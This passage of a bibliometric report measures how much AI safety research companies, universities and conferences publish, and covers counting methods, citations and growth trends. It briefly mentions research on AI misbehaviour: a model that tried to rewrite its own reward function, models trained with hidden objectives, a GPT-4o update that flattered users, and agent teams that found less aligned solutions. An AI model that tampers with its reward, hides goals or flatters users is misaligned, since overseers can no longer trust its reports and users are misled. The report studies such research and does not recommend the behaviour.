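| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 61 | 80 |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, or 86 percent.

### The papers the search missed

A fault in the code left 19 papers out of the first version of the dataset, which was 24 percent of the corrected total. The first version missed 10 of the 31 papers on human feedback but only 2 of the 19 on interpretability, so the correction raised human feedback's share of the total from 34 to 39 percent and lowered interpretability's from 28 to 24 percent.

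The main conclusions did not change. The four largest categories stayed in the same order, and Delaney and colleagues named the same three subjects as likely to remain neglected. The clearest difference was in unlearning, which went from no papers to two. The corrected text still credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the category now has 19. Anthropic's share could be from 63 to 74 percent, depending on who wrote the two added papers. In September 2025, a year after publication, the summary by Delaney and colleagues on their institute's website still gave the old total of 61.

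Other papers were missing because of the search rules, which the correction did not change. The Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability work from the period. Conmy listed two blog posts and five papers, two of which counted only under a broad definition of interpretability. Delaney replied that most of the papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link from the company's website. The team declined to add them because making an exception for one company would have been inconsistent with how it treated the others.

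That was a reasonable way to protect the comparison, but the omissions could still distort it. If Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version, DeepMind and OpenAI wrote five between them, and five more from DeepMind would double their combined total.

The study counted Anthropic's Circuits Updates, a series of informal notes on interpretability, because Anthropic's website linked to them as papers. Conmy thought the two DeepMind blog posts were of a similar standard, but DeepMind did not present them as papers. Delaney preferred to accept whatever each company presented as a paper. This spares the analyst some difficult judgements, but a company that uses the term more loosely gets a higher count for similar work.

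The zero for multi-agent safety is also partly a result of the search. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, and had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents. The search missed such work because some papers had first authors outside DeepMind, some had no link from DeepMind's website, and some had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of the search terms.

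### Predicting what companies will neglect

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked how much incentive reputation, regulation and usefulness gave the companies to work on each category.

Human feedback does well on all three, apart from speculative methods such as debate. It makes chatbots more useful and less likely to offend people or produce illegal content. The incentives for interpretability are mixed. Most customers won't notice it, but it impresses the technical staff companies want to hire. If governments require AI systems to explain their decisions, a company with good interpretability tools will have an advantage, though companies may also fear that better tools would bring such rules sooner.

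Companies have strong reasons to work on safety evaluations, since they can use the results to reassure regulators and customers. But they also have a reason to make the tests too easy, so Delaney and colleagues thought it valuable for governments and philanthropists to support evaluations no matter how much the companies were doing.

They expected three categories to stay neglected. Research on model organisms of misalignment could alarm the public, strengthen the case for regulation, and expose a company to legal liability by showing that it knew of a danger. In multi-agent safety, each developer has less to fear from critics or regulators because, when systems from several developers cause harm together, nobody may be able to tell which developer was responsible. Safety by design would probably mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, and companies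 have little commercial reason to do that while the method keeps working.

Delaney and colleagues expected somewhat more work on power-seeking, honesty, control and unlearning, and more use of AI in safety research. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why control wasn't on the neglected list, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have few incentives to pursue it. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that control did not conflict with the companies' incentives, so they might take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. The same commenter questioned the argument about model organisms, because if researchers found it difficult to build misaligned models, that would suggest that alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation.

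The analysis also left out the values of companies' staff and leaders. Delaney and colleagues recognised that these might lead to more safety research than commercial incentives alone would, but they couldn't tell which subjects would benefit. They noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue working on them regardless of commercial incentives.

### How the forecast has held up

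From January 2025 to July 2026, Anthropic listed 56 entries on its alignment blog, two of which only announced a fellowship and a new team. At least seven of the other 54 involve models that researchers deliberately gave a bad trait. In one, they trained a model to have a hidden objective and used it to practise detecting such objectives. In another, they released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

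The seven publications can't be compared directly with the single paper in the 2022–2024 count, because they include blog posts and some would probably go under honesty or evaluations if each were given only one category, as in that count. The one-category rule hid related work in the original study too. Delaney and colleagues discussed a model that tried to rewrite its own reward function under the power-seeking category, while noting the overlap with model organisms. But two of the seven are replications whose main subject is a model organism, so the category is clearly no longer neglected at Anthropic. The incentives analysis was wrong about the company's behaviour, although its stated exception for Anthropic was right.

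The other two predictions of neglect fit Anthropic's blog better. Only one of the 54 entries is mainly about groups of AI systems working together. It reports that teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. None of the 54 proposes an alternative to deep learning. Two describe ways of confining dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can remove it or switch it off, but the models are still ordinary neural networks.

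Work also increased in the areas the study predicted. The blog now includes research on control and honesty, and several projects in which AI agents do safety research. In one, agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

There is less evidence about the other two companies. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on AI control, which fits the expectation that companies would take up the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment in 2025, but safety evaluations were already common and nobody expected them to disappear. Neither example is evidence about the three categories that were predicted to stay neglected. Judging the forecast for all three companies would require repeating the original search for 2025 and 2026, with broader rules so that it doesn't miss work like Melting Pot again.

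### A collection that others can repeat

An annual count needs a fixed list of sources for each company. A reasonable list would include arXiv, the main conferences, and the company's research and news pages, alignment blogs and system cards. For Google DeepMind, it would also include posts by named staff on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The analyst should write down the search terms and cut-off dates before looking at the results, and run the search at the same time each year. Software can do much of the routine work. For example, *The Guardrail*, a free website with public code, collects new arXiv papers every day and labels them with a language model.

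Company websites change, so the analyst should save a dated copy of every page searched, along with the code and the raw results. Without those copies, nobody can tell whether a paper missing from last year's count was absent from the website or overlooked.

The analyst should next remove duplicates, since the same work may appear as an arXiv paper, a conference paper and a blog post. For August 2023, Anthropic lists both a paper on tracing a model's outputs to its training data and a summary of that paper. Google accompanied its Argon report with a blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The analyst should record each of these pairs as one piece of work, date it by its first appearance, and list the other versions beneath it. The analyst should also label each piece by format, so that readers can see totals for papers alone and for all formats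 together. If a company's output appears to grow after it opens a new blog, readers can then use the papers-only total to check whether the growth depends on the blog.

Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose a website search finds 50 papers, an arXiv search finds 40, and 25 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the arXiv search should find the same fraction of all papers as it found of the website papers, which is 25 out of 50, or half. The estimated total is then

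papers found on websites × papers found on arXiv ÷ papers found in both

which gives 50 × 40 ÷ 25, or 80. The searches found 65 different papers between them, so about 15 are missing. The true number is higher if some papers tend to escape both searches, as "Melting Pot 2.0" did. Asking researchers at each company to check the list, as Conmy did unprompted, would help to find those.

The analyst should publish the full list, including rejected papers and the reason for each rejection. Delaney and colleagues released their papers, categories and code, so Conmy could check the part he knew best. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post also asked for a flowchart showing how many papers remained after each step. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* added research that companies had released in other forms to the study's data. Stein-Perlman invited corrections and warned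 that the spreadsheet was unreliable, with inconsistent rules for inclusion and little coverage of collaborations with outside researchers.

When a correction reveals a gap in the search, the analyst should change the search rule and rerun it for every company and every year. Adding only the papers that someone complained about would favour the companies whose staff complain. The new version should give the old and new totals side by side, and the new total should replace the old one wherever else it appears, including on the publisher's website.

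## Crediting papers to companies

Many papers on an analyst's final list have authors from several organisations, so the analyst has to decide which organisations get credit. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 ways of doing this. Gauffriau's earlier study of 99 bibliometric papers found that the choice could affect the results in two thirds of them, yet many analysts never explain why they chose their method.

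### One paper under three rules

A hypothetical paper has ten authors. Five work at a university, including the first author. Four work at Company A, including the senior researcher who ran the project and is listed last. One works at Company B.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lead-organisation count, by first author | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
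| Fractional count, by author | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An any-affiliation count measures how many papers a company took part in. Company B gets as much credit as Company A, and the organisations' totals add up to more than the actual number of papers.

A lead-organisation count shows how many papers a company directed, which is useful for finding out what the company chose to work on. Analysts often treat the first author as the leader, but *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) lists several problems with this. Some fields list authors alphabetically, a growing number of papers have joint first authors, and group leaders often come last. In the invented paper, a first-author count gives Company A no credit, even though its researcher ran the project.

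A fractional count estimates the share of the published work that a company's staff contributed, assuming that all authors contributed equally. Dividing the credit equally among organisations instead would give Company B a third of the paper for one author in ten. For this reason, Waltman and van Eck (2015) generally prefer to divide by author in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*.

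The choice matters most for companies that often work with universities. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. It found 1,919 with both company and university authors, most of them led by universities. An any-affiliation count therefore credits companies with much work that others led. In the 2026 conference tracker, for example, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107.

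The tracker also applies its lead rule more strictly to companies than to other organisations. A company gets credit only if its authors led the paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that the classifier credited the Montreal research institute Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-written or mentored. The tracker also credits fellowship programmes that appear only in a paper's acknowledgements. The lead counts are therefore more useful for comparing companies with each other than for comparing them with institutes or fellowships.

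Even finding out where the authors work takes effort. Yamauchi and Katsurai read affiliations directly from the papers because databases often omit them, and found them written in 25,581 different ways. Software matched most of these to standard names, but four people spent about 35 hours deciding whether 1,842 institutions were academic or commercial.

### Eleven institutions compared

Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting to compare five companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Their peer-reviewed version, published in 2026, has the same overall totals.

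The researchers included generative AI papers with an author at any of the eleven institutions. They used OpenAlex, company websites, and the Anthropic and OpenAI papers that Delaney and colleagues had already collected. They removed editorials, corrections and papers with duplicate titles. After the keyword search and language-model check picked out the safety papers, a model assigned each one to a single category.

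Strauss and colleagues counted each author toward only one institution, choosing one of the eleven in their study over any other the author listed. Someone with posts at both Google DeepMind and a British university would therefore count entirely as Google DeepMind, which tilts the credit toward the eleven.

Before fractional counting, the study's table lists 383 safety and reliability papers from companies and 795 from universities. The next row, labelled "All Generative AI", lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers. These add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 fewer than the 9,439 papers reported in the abstract. Since 1,178 is also the total number of safety papers, the second row must leave them out. Dividing the first row by the second therefore gives safety shares that are too high, at 18 percent for companies and 13 percent for universities.

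| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| All generative AI papers | 2,540 | 6,899 |
| Safety share | 15% | 12% |
| Safety papers, fractional count | 255 | 438 |
| All papers, fractional count | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety share, fractional count | 17% | 12% |

The fractional figures confirm this reading, because their total is also correct only if the safety papers are added to the row labelled "all". Strauss and colleagues give the companies' fractional share as 16 percent, but 255 out of 1,527 is 16.7 percent.

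The companies' share is higher in the fractional count because their staff made up more of the author lists on safety papers than on other papers. On average, companies received 0.67 of the credit for a safety paper and 0.59 for any other paper. The total of 9,439 may count some papers more than once, because Strauss and colleagues recorded each pairing of a paper with an institution separately, and some papers had authors at more than one of the eleven institutions.

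Safety, broadly defined, made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' published generative AI research than of the universities'. But Google accounts for 969 of the 1,527 fractional company papers, so this result mostly reflects Google's research. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 126, so either could have a very different safety share without changing the average much.

### Gaps in a small company's record

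A study that relied on OpenAlex alone would have left out Anthropic. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found so little of OpenAI's work there that they added 82 publications by hand for *Who is leading in AI?*, their comparison of companies' research and computing.

Strauss and colleagues credit Anthropic with 62 fractional papers, or roughly 15 a year since its founding in 2021. Overlooking three papers that Anthropic's staff wrote without outside coauthors would lower a typical year's count by a fifth. Missing papers can also change the company's safety share. If 40 of the 62 were about safety, the share would be 65 percent. Adding ten overlooked safety papers would raise it to 69 percent, while adding ten overlooked capabilities papers would lower it to 56 percent. Ten papers could change Google DeepMind's share by only about one percentage point.

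The figure for Meta also looks too low. Strauss and colleagues, who did not search Meta's website, credit the company with 64 fractional papers, compared with 369 for Microsoft and 969 for Google DeepMind. Yet Yamauchi and Katsurai found that Meta published more papers jointly with universities (98) than Google did (57). Their study covers different years and all of AI, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAlex missed much of Meta's work.

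The largest known gap is the roughly 13,000 citations to "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues. The dataset contained only an earlier version with a different title and no citations, so the paper count included the work without its citations. Including them would have raised OpenAI's citation total by 73 percent, from 17,709 to about 30,700.

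### What citations add

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies in the fractional count, but the companies received far more citations.

| | Citations per paper | Fractional papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
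| All five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| All six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Google DeepMind had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. For safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Färber and Tampakis (2023) had already found, in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, that Google's AI papers had more citations than those of any leading university.

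Citations show how much other researchers used the work, which a paper count can't. OpenAI and Anthropic look minor by paper count, but their average paper was cited much more often than a university's. Even after Strauss and colleagues accounted for some topics being more popular than others, a company paper had about a 9 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with no more than about 2 percent for a university paper.

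Citations are a poor measure of safety effort because researchers cite papers for many reasons. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) grouped about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences by funding source. Papers with industry funding had 304 citations on average, compared with 171 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 49 for papers that named no funder. The medians were 86, 44 and 10, so a few highly cited papers don't explain the whole difference.

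One likely reason is that companies release tools, datasets and models that other researchers use and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library from Meta. Companies also hire established researchers, whose work already has an audience. Industry-funded papers cite each other more than other papers cite them, but the difference is only about two percentage points, and the equivalent gap is larger for the other two groups.

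Gnewuch and Ruas warn that highly cited research is not necessarily excellent. They also found only a weak correlation, 0.133, between funding and citations. They conclude that funding explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, less than 2 percent. Knowing who funded a paper therefore helps little in predicting how often it will be cited.

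Many of the researchers who cited the paper by Ouyang and colleagues were probably interested in making chatbots more useful. But if an analyst classes the paper as alignment research, all 13,000 of its citations count as influence on safety.

Citation totals also favour older papers. Strauss and colleagues counted every citation to date, so a paper from 2020 had about five years to accumulate them and one from March 2025 had hardly any time. Cottier and colleagues counted only citations from the year of publication and the following three years. This is fairer, but counts for recent papers are still incomplete because the window for a 2025 paper closes at the end of 2028.

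The two studies also credit citations differently. Cottier and colleagues gave every company on a paper all of the paper's citations, while Strauss and colleagues divided them by author, so a company's total in one study isn't comparable with its total in the other. Waltman and van Eck argue that giving everyone full credit favours fields where collaboration is common and joint papers attract extra citations.

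### Research on AI in use

Strauss and colleagues wanted to know whether companies study what happens after people start using their products. They found that company safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight high-risk areas: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, misinformation, effects on people's behaviour, factual and coding errors, copyright, and disclosure.

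Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 fractional papers (4 percent) matched. Eight were about misinformation, nine about medicine, and six about behavioural risks such as persuasion. None covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

The 4 percent is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for a wider audience, wrongly presents it as a share of safety research. It says the other 96 percent of companies' "safety" work stopped before deployment, which the study doesn't support.

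Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Companies hold records of how people use their products, but publishing evidence of harm could lead to lawsuits or drive away customers. Researchers who worry mainly about a future system acting on its own tend to study the model in isolation and pay less attention to the product and its users.

Their main example is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI later admitted that it had no tests tracking such flattery in deployment. Strauss and colleagues argued that competition for market share led the company to rush the release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI's culture puts useful answers ahead of keeping people on the site.

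Only 6 percent of the universities' papers matched the search, although universities don't sell chatbots. The companies' commercial incentives might explain the gap of about two percentage points between the two groups, but something else must explain why both figures are so low. Strauss and colleagues say that academics can't get the data they would need, which is plausible. But when they used language models to examine the papers on testing and evaluation, they found that companies and universities divided their work between pre-deployment and post-deployment topics in similar proportions.

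The search terms are also a rough guide to what a paper studies. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that covered only patients and diagnoses. The financial terms would match a paper on using a language model to analyse company accounts, even if the paper did not cover risk. Only 18 percent of the finance papers, from companies and universities together, were about safety.

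Companies may also report this kind of work outside papers. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and they cite an Anthropic report on criminals using its model Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. In *Implementing AI Governance*, Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in writing on how organisations govern AI. Academic papers tended to emphasise principles and controls before deployment, while reports and other non-academic documents more often covered oversight after deployment. This finding supports the objection only indirectly, because organisational governance is a different subject from the safety of models.

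Research done before release can prevent harm afterward. Strauss and colleagues' classifier labeled several papers on flattery and persuasion as alignment research. The study is good evidence that few published papers discuss these high-risk uses, but much weaker evidence about why so few do.

### When the company itself changes

A count over several years also depends on which research groups are treated as part of the company. The main example is the April 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. An analyst who tracks papers by the DeepMind name will see a sudden change in the count even if every researcher carries on as before.

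| Invented figures | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Google Brain, 2022 | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 40 | 700 | 5.7% |

In this example, DeepMind's safety output appears to grow by a third while its safety share falls by more than two fifths, though neither change results from a decision about research.

The main studies treat Google and DeepMind in three different ways. Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate from the rest of Google because it had long operated with considerable independence. Delaney and colleagues counted Google Brain's papers only after Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, so their total for Google DeepMind includes Brain for roughly the second half of the period they studied. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind for every year. This avoids a break in the data at the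 merger, but their "Google DeepMind" includes people elsewhere in Google, so the fall in output they found after 2023 may not have happened entirely at DeepMind.

The boundary between Google DeepMind and the rest of Google has kept changing. Strauss and colleagues cite a January 2025 news report that Google was folding more of its AI teams into DeepMind. Google's own conference announcements don't count the groups' papers separately. Google (2026) gave a single total of over 130 ICML papers for researchers across the company, including Google Research and Google DeepMind. A few months earlier, Google had given a combined total of more than 95 papers for ICLR.

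Researchers also move between companies. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI, and the papers they wrote there still count toward OpenAI. A fall in safety papers at OpenAI and a rise at Anthropic could therefore come from the same researchers continuing their work at a different company.

The safest long-term series for Google combines Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind in every year. An analyst can use the affiliations printed on each paper to add separate figures for DeepMind and Brain up to April 2023, but shouldn't join DeepMind's earlier figures to those of the merged laboratory.

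## Measuring growth across the whole research field

Mergers and job moves can distort one company's record, but they barely affect a count of the whole field, because a paper stays in the total wherever its authors work. Field-wide counts can therefore help researchers judge whether safety research is growing, and whether it is growing faster than AI research as a whole. The main evidence comes from ETO's database, which covers AI articles of every kind, and from studies of the leading AI conferences.

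### ETO's two percent

ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles released between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 percent, so researchers released about four times as many articles in 2023 as in 2018. Even so, ETO put safety at only about 2 percent of AI research. In the previous edition, which covered 2017 to 2022, ETO counted about 30,000 articles, found growth of 315 percent, and also put safety at 2 percent.

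The 2 percent figure is an average over six years, during which safety's share rose. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, researchers released about 1.2 million AI articles between 2017 and 2022, and annual output grew by 121 percent. Safety output multiplied by 4.15 while AI output multiplied by 2.21, so safety's share nearly doubled. If both grew at a steady rate, the share rose from about 1.7 percent in 2017 to 3.2 percent in 2022.

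The date-based rules in ETO's classifier could exaggerate this rise, while false positives could hide some of it. If the classifier wrongly labels 1 percent of other articles as safety research and finds 80 percent of safety articles, the true share of safety articles roughly tripled.

The current edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO reports growth by country in two matching tables, one for safety research and one for all AI research.

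| Country | Safety articles | Growth in safety | Growth in all AI | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists. India's growth rate is very high mainly because it started from only about 65 articles in 2019, assuming steady growth. The country shares in the two lists imply worldwide totals of about 56,000 safety articles and 1.8 million AI articles, which would make safety about 3 percent of AI articles.

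ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on AI in medicine grew 213 percent and research on large language models grew 886 percent over the same six years. Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole, but probably more slowly than research on language models, the systems that frontier companies build.

### The companies at the top of the table

ETO ranks companies by an any-affiliation count. The table adds each company's total for all AI articles.

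| Company | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Tencent | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | Not in top ten | – |
| Nvidia | 83 | 1,614 | 5.1% |
| Baidu | 76 | 1,809 | 4.2% |

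The ranking partly follows how many AI articles each company publishes overall. In ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and IBM are also the three largest publishers of AI articles of every kind, in the same order. Google's 363 may be too low, because ETO does not group the parts of an organisation under their parent and so may have left out articles whose authors listed only DeepMind as their affiliation.

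Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although both are closely associated with AI safety. One reason is that they publish few papers. A company needed more than 76 safety articles to pass Baidu, while Strauss and colleagues, using a fractional count, credited OpenAI and Anthropic with just over 60 generative AI papers each, on all subjects. Another reason is that ETO relies on sources such as OpenAlex, which miss much of what the two companies publish on their own websites.

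ETO's broad definition also raises the rank of companies that work on ordinary reliability and fairness. Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, ranks eighth, although it isn't a frontier AI company. The table ranks companies by how many articles they publish on safety in this broad sense, so it doesn't show that Bosch puts more effort into safety than Anthropic does.

### Why the American share keeps falling

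In successive editions, the share of safety articles with an American author fell from 40 to 30 to 21 percent.

| Edition | Safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

Part of the decline is probably real, since American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's top ten. But slower growth can't explain why the number of American articles fell between the last two editions. The latest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American researchers published more in 2024 than in 2018, so their total should have risen.

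Changes to the database explain at least some of the fall. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for identifying authors' organisations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. ETO warned that this lowered some counts. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial index, which cut about 7 percent of all publications. A loss of 7 percent would have reduced the American total from about 13,500 to 12,550, so the corrected affiliations probably account for much of the remaining fall.

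The drop from 40 to 30 percent came before these changes. The worldwide total rose by about 15,000 articles and the American total by only about 1,500, and a one-year shift in the period covered is unlikely to explain that difference. Many of the added articles probably had no recorded affiliation. ETO counts such articles in the worldwide total but can't assign them to a country, so they lower every country's share. Missing affiliations still seem common, since at least 43 percent of safety articles in the current edition have no recorded author from any of the ten leading countries.

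Other results also change between editions. In the 2018–2023 edition, ETO named Google first among the top three publishers of safety articles, along with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In the next edition, Google came seventh. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* used ETO's first results to report that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021. The current tables imply 4.5 percent for 2019 to 2024, even though they also show American safety research growing faster than American AI research overall.

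An analyst therefore shouldn't join the editions into one series. Growth figures from a single edition are safer because each edition uses the same methods for every year it covers. Even these figures probably understate recent growth, since ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

### Safety papers at the leading conferences

Conference proceedings avoid many of these problems because the organisers publish a complete list each year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It classes 2,328 of them as safety research under its narrow definition, which covers misalignment and frontier risks.

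| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of papers rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but that figure depends heavily on the nine safety papers found in 2019. If the classifier missed five others that year, the actual rise was only 16-fold. The increase from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026 is more than fivefold and is based on many more papers.

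Growth was uneven across topics. Interpretability has the most conference papers over the whole period, with 657. Control has only 9 and model organisms 5, although Anthropic's blog includes work on both.

The 2026 row will change once it includes NeurIPS. The published count stops before September 24, when the conference notified authors of its decisions, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 papers to its main track in 2025. If it accepted as many in 2026, and safety's share was again 8.3 percent, it would add about 440 safety papers and bring the year's total to roughly 1,440. An analyst who adds the NeurIPS papers should leave out the 88 journal papers that the conference is also featuring (NeurIPS, 2026), because the journals selected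 those.

### Who is writing the additional papers

Most of the growth comes from outside the frontier companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper was counted twice, these total only 232, or 10 percent. The search missed around a tenth of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion.

The share of safety papers linked to established safety organisations or their funders has also fallen. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of these organisations and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers from 2026 that were available in full.

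Nine papers are a poor baseline, but the decline doesn't depend on them. Over all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link. Excluding 2026, the share was about 450 of 1,350, or a third. In 2026 it was about 150 of 950, or 16%, roughly half as much. Part of this fall could come from the list, since a paper from a new safety group counts as an outside paper until somebody adds the group.

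The number of linked papers rose but their share fell, because other researchers increased their output faster than the dedicated organisations did. This is good evidence that safety has become a mainstream research subject. We can infer very little from it about whether OpenAI or Anthropic has changed its priorities, because the field's total would hardly change if either company stopped publishing.

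### Two other conference counts

*Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, supports the tracker's trend with a larger collection. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. The largest jump again came between 2023 and 2024, when the share went from 1.5 to 4.0 percent. Ethics papers stayed at around 5 to 7 percent, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

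The study first used a language model to screen every paper, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model then narrowed these to the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as the paper's other goals. When the researchers repeated the second step on a sample with a model from a different company, the two models' classifications matched for 85 percent of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The exact total is therefore uncertain, but the growth finding is more secure because the share of safety papers rose in much the same way with or without the second step.

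The agreement between the two studies is less impressive than it looks, because they share three conferences that supply most of the papers in the larger study. Both also used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, so their results could easily contain the same errors. They differ on the topics of the early safety papers. *Whose Safety?* puts more than half of the 2020 papers under interpretability and related work, while the tracker has adversarial robustness as the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

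For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI used keywords to find papers on responsible AI at six conferences. It counted 1,521 in 2025, up 19 percent from 1,278 in 2024. Papers on "security and safety" rose by 23 percent, from 521 to 641. But the total number of papers accepted at the six conferences rose by 36 percent, from 11,738 to 15,945, according to *Whose Safety?*. The share of papers on security and safety therefore fell slightly, from 4.4 to 4.0 percent, in a year when both model-based studies found a large rise.

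The counts conflict partly because the studies categorize papers differently. The AI Index has a separate category for transparency and explainability, with 405 papers in 2025, which probably includes much of the interpretability work that the other two studies count as safety. A keyword list can also miss papers that use newer terms, so the model-based counts are probably more accurate for 2025. Still, the disagreement with the AI Index shows that the size of the measured increase depends on the method.

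The index also shows American responsible AI papers falling from 788 to 394 in a single year, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. But it is suspicious that American output halved while the conferences were growing so quickly, and given ETO's experience, it would be sensible to check the affiliation data before interpreting the change.

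### How 2 percent and 8.3 percent fit together

ETO's figure of 2 percent and the tracker's 8.3 percent are based on different definitions, venues and years. The difference in years matters most, as the shares for comparable periods show.

| Period | ETO, all AI articles | Tracker, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | About 2% (from 2018) | 0.9% (from 2019) |
| 2019–2024 | About 3% (implied) | 1.9% |
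| 2025 | – | 6.1% |
| 2026 | – | 8.3% |

The tracker's share is lower than ETO's for similar years. It is higher only in later years, which ETO's published tables don't yet cover. The 2 percent figure is an average over years when safety papers were much rarer, so it is not a current figure.

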